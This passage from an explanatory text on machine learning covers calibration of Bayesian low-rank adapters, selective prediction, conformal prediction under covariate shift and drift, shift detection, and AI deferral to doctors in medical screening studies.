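*BLoB* (2024) replaces the Laplace approximation with variational inference and learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), or TFB, adds as much random noise to a finished adapter's weights as it can without noticeably worsening the fit on familiar data. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) borrow from sparse Gaussian processes and report an 84% reduction in ECE in the best case, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources.

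Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several of these methods, including their own ScalaBL, which learns only one variance for each of an adapter's eight ranks. The table gives their results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, again after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. The last column averages the results for biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

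| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.175 | 0.260 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.122 | 0.222 |
| TFB | 0.110 | 0.212 |
| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.056 | 0.142 |
| BLoB | 0.052 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, did about as well as the best Bayesian methods, even on the unfamiliar subjects. It also needs only one pass per question, while most of the others need ten. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes, but its memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier.

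Bayesian adapters may be more useful when the base model knows little about a subject and training examples are scarce. With 160 training examples of a commonsense reasoning task, BLoB lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.241 to 0.119. With 10,234 examples, it lowered the ECE from 0.047 to 0.028. Temperature scaling reached 0.124 with the 160 training examples, but it also used a validation set of about 30,000 labelled examples, which is unlikely to be available when training data is that scarce.

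Both comparisons used openly available models, and neither paper reports a Bayesian adapter in a commercial product. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Bayesian language models were not widely used, perhaps because they require a lot of computation and pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated.

### Errors in the base model

All of these methods average over the adapters alone. The base weights W₀ are the same in every sampled model, so an error in them can remain after averaging. Suppose a base model learned the name of an office-holder who has since lost an election, and it gives the old name a logit of 5. If this logit has a variance of 1 across the sampled adapters, the formula for averaged confidence lowers the probability of the old name only from 0.993 to 0.986. An ensemble of adapters has the same weakness because its members share W₀.

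Samplawski and colleagues' results fit this objection. They found that all the methods had nearly the same accuracy on OpenBookQA, and attributed this to the base model's knowledge. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) similarly found that the effects of fine-tuning in English carried over to other languages only up to a limit that depended on the base model.

Yang and colleagues argue for applying Bayesian methods to adapters because fine-tuning is where such methods have most to correct. Pretraining uses so much data, they argue, that the base model is already reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuning on a few thousand examples makes it overconfident. This argument is convincing for familiar questions but weaker under shift, because good calibration on the pretraining distribution does not guarantee good calibration on a rare language or a changed fact.

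Bayesian adapters can still respond to some kinds of shift. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to radiology images, a vision-language model with one ordinary adapter stayed confident in its wrong answers, while the Bayesian versions became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. Noise can disturb the layers that the adapters modify, so different adapters may react to it differently. An outdated fact causes no such disturbance, so the sampled models may all repeat it.

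## Using uncertainty to decide when to trust a prediction

An uncertainty estimate rarely restores the accuracy a classifier loses under shift. Temperature scaling, for example, leaves every predicted class unchanged. The benefit depends on how people use the estimate. A hospital can send uncertain cases to a doctor or collect more labels for them, and developers can watch the estimates for signs that the data have changed.

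### Selective prediction

A selective classifier answers only if its confidence is at least a threshold θ. Otherwise it abstains, and usually a person decides instead. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ θ)

selective risk = P(wrong and confidence ≥ θ) / coverage

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. It depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so even a badly calibrated network can have a good curve.

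Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below a target with high probability. Their method tries a series of thresholds on held-back labelled examples. If the classifier answers n of these examples and gets k wrong, the method computes the error rate b at which k or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only δ:

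Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

It then looks for the highest coverage at which b is below the target. With 1,000 answers, no mistakes and δ = 0.001, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so b is 0.7%. (The full method uses a smaller δ for each threshold, because it tries several.)

The thresholds were set on about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 5,000. When the network classified every image without abstaining, it was wrong on about 6.5% of them.

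| Target error rate | Coverage on test images | Error rate on answered test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. The next table shows what can happen to 1,000 inputs when they don't.

| Confidence | Inputs before shift | Wrong before shift | Inputs after shift | Wrong after shift |
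|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 700 | 14 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 31 | 250 | 75 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 250 | 125 |

Before the shift, a threshold of 0.7 gives 45 errors in 900 answers, or 5%. After the shift, it gives 125 errors in 750 answers, or 16.7%. Abstaining still helps, since the model would get 25% wrong if it answered all 1,000 inputs. But even with a threshold of 0.9, the model answers only half of the inputs and gets 10% of those wrong.

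Part of the increase comes from the larger share of answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. If each confidence band had kept its old error rate, the larger share would have raised the overall error rate from 5% to 6.5%. The rest comes from more frequent mistakes at the same confidence.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* measured a similar loss on images of the digestive tract. On a random split of the data, the most confident quarter of predictions were all correct. When the image resolution changed, 85.2% of the most confident quarter were correct, compared with 68.3% of all predictions. Within that quarter, the classifier missed 39% of the abnormal cases.

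### Groups that gain less from abstention

Abstaining can raise average accuracy while making predictions worse for some groups. In the cows and camels example, the classifier that used both shape and background had a confidence of 0.99 when the two cues agreed and 0.68 when they conflicted. In use, a confidence threshold of 0.9 raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, at a coverage of 50%. But when an animal appears against the unusual background, the cues agree only if the shape is misleading too, so every answer the classifier gives for these animals is wrong.

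Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on five datasets with shortcuts. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell as the network abstained more. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the second worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

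Jones and colleagues explain the effect of abstaining with a margin, which equals the network's confidence when its prediction is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Confidence here is half the log odds of the predicted class, so it is zero at a probability of one half. With a threshold of 1, the network abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each group are normal with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with a mean margin of 1, abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining predictions from 84% to 96%. In a group with a mean of −0.2, it lowers accuracy from 42% to 35%, because more of the confident predictions are wrong than right. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

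Networks trained with group DRO had more similar margins across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset. But group DRO cannot help with groups the developer has not identified.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The common "split" version works with any trained model:

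1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model has not seen in training.
2. Give each one a score for how badly its label fits the prediction. If the model predicts a number μ(x), the usual score is |y − μ(x)|.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output the interval μ(x) ± q.

The interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the model is poor, although a poor model will have wide intervals. The proof assumes that the n + 1 examples, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1). Under dataset shift, the new example may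 be more likely than the others to have a large score, so the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, so intervals with 90% coverage overall may contain the true value for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones.

### Weights for the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee with importance weights. Suppose someone shuffles the n + 1 examples, and we have to guess which is the new one. Without a shift, each has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the probability for example i is proportional to its density ratio:

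p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new input's own share is w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold q is then the smallest score at which the running total of the shares reaches 1 − α.

Suppose a network predicts how long operations will take, and its errors on ten held-back patients range from 2 to 30 minutes. As in the earlier importance-weighting example, patients under 60, who make up 80% of the training data, each have a weight of 0.625, and older patients each have a weight of 2.5. The table gives the shares when the new patient is in the older group.

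| Error in minutes | Age group | Equal share | Running total | Weighted share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 7 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 9 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 12 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
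| 15 | Older | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 18 | Younger | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 30 | Older | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| New patient (infinite) | Older | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

For 80% coverage, equal weights give an interval of ±18 minutes, and importance weights give ±30 minutes. For 90% coverage, the weighted interval is infinitely wide, because the shares of the ten known scores add up to only 0.8. This interval is useless for planning an operation, but it correctly reflects that two older patients are too few to support a 90% guarantee.

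Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% after a simulated covariate shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the exact weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. This dataset has only five inputs, so estimated weights may not work as well on images. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the same approach handles label shift if the weights are ratios of label probabilities.

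If the estimated weights ŵ are wrong, the coverage guarantee holds for the wrong population. When the estimated weights average 1 over the training distribution and come from separate data, coverage in use can fall below its target by up to half the average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| over that distribution. If the developer estimates the older patients' weight as 1.5 instead of 2.5 and the younger patients' as 0.875 instead of 0.625, the shortfall can reach ½(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.2, so an 80% target guarantees only 60% coverage.

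Even exact weights fail if p(y|x) changes. If surgeons at a new hospital take 20 minutes longer over the same operations, the model's past errors no longer indicate how large its errors will be there.

### Adjusting to drift over time

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption about p(y|x) by using feedback. Their method needs the true answer after each prediction. It replaces the fixed α with a value α_t that changes at every step:

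α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The proof does not assume anything about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t is its starting value plus the sum of all the changes, the average number of misses cannot stray far from α. After T predictions, the difference is at most

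(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 predictions, or about 72 years of daily stock prices.

In practice the method adapted much faster. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how strongly share prices would fluctuate. Over two-year windows, its coverage stayed within the range chance alone would produce. Intervals with a fixed α failed badly for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They feature four shares on which the fixed method clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

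*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. For example, nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one would have 90% coverage. The method also needs feedback, so it suits share prices, which are known the next day, better than cancer screening, where a missed cancer may take years to appear.

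### Choosing examples to label

Developers who can obtain only a few new labels can use active learning to choose which examples to label. In the earlier example of two networks that disagreed about a cow on sand, one label was enough to settle which network was right. If one photograph in 100 shows a cow on sand, random labelling needs about 100 labels on average to find the first, whereas labelling photographs on which the networks disagree could find one with the first label.

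But uncertain inputs are a poor sample for measuring accuracy. Suppose the developer can label 100 of the 1,000 inputs after the shift. If all 100 come from the 250 inputs with confidence below 0.7, about 50 of the predictions will be wrong, and the developer might conclude that the error rate is 50% instead of 25%. The developer would also miss every mistake made with a confidence of 0.7 or more. A random sample of 100 would contain about 25 mistakes, half of them with a confidence of 0.7 or more. It is therefore sensible to label some randomly chosen inputs as well.

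Active learning also causes a shift, because each choice of input depends on the labels collected so far, so the examples are not exchangeable. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes earlier work on this "feedback covariate shift", which found weights that restore the conformal guarantee after one round of such choices.

### Detecting that the data have moved

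A developer can detect a shift without labels by monitoring the overall level of uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier abstained on 10% of inputs before the shift and 25% after it. Suppose the developer raises an alarm if the classifier abstains on more than 20 of the next 100 inputs. This would cause a false alarm in fewer than one in 1,000 such batches when there is no shift, and would detect the shift in about 85% of batches after it occurs.

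An alarm based on falling confidence can give false warnings or miss a real loss of accuracy. A harmless change, such as a new image format, might make the network less confident without making it less accurate. When Su and colleagues tested networks on unseen subtypes, confidence fell much less than accuracy, so the alarm would have understated the loss. It also misses concept shift, such as a revised diagnostic guideline, because the inputs and the network's outputs stay the same.

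Checking a random sample of answered inputs covers these cases. If the error rate is 5%, the developer should expect about 10 mistakes in 200 answers, give or take 3. At the shifted rate of 16.7%, the expected number is about 33.

Hospitals can run such checks before they rely on a system. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, describes a "shadow mode" in which the system makes predictions that doctors do not see. Developers can then look for shift and changes in calibration without affecting anyone's care.

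### Deferral to doctors

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested a simple form of deferral on eye scans from people with macular degeneration. The system estimated the probability that each patient needed an injection, and the researchers deferred every case with an estimate between 20% and 80%. This removed 89 of 412 examinations, including 36 of the system's 61 errors. Accuracy was 92.3% on the rest, compared with 85.2% on all 412. These figures do not include doctors' accuracy on the deferred cases, so they do not show how accurate the system and doctors would be together.

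A Spanish breast-screening trial of 31,301 women, published in 2026, measured the combined result of using an AI system and radiologists. The AI system classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read each of the others with its support (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). The trial compared this approach with ordinary reading by two radiologists.

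| Measure | Two radiologists | AI with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | | −63.6% |

The radiologists did about a third of the usual work, and the programme found more cancers but also recalled more healthy women. Allegretto reports that the recall rate met the trial's standard of being no worse than usual, but according to the trial's abstract, on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, it did not. Detection and recall rates rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which takes images of the breast in layers.

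*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how many cancers deferral would miss, because radiologists in this German study still read every examination. The AI system tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of these, or 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 62 per 10,000 in the whole study. This count excludes any cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed.

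The tags may also have influenced the radiologists. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal when at least one of them used the AI software, and 2.3 when neither did. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of examinations may have differed. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

Deferral in skin-cancer screening has also relied on people to catch some cancers. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed an AI system for its first three months at a hospital trust in north-west England. Dermatologists checked the cases that the system would have discharged, and their checks led to four cancer diagnoses among lesions it had classified as benign. The system's exact diagnosis was right for only 28.6%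 of the biopsied lesions in the main comparison. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that a shift in the inputs may be one reason, since clinic photographs are probably of lower quality than those in the training data.
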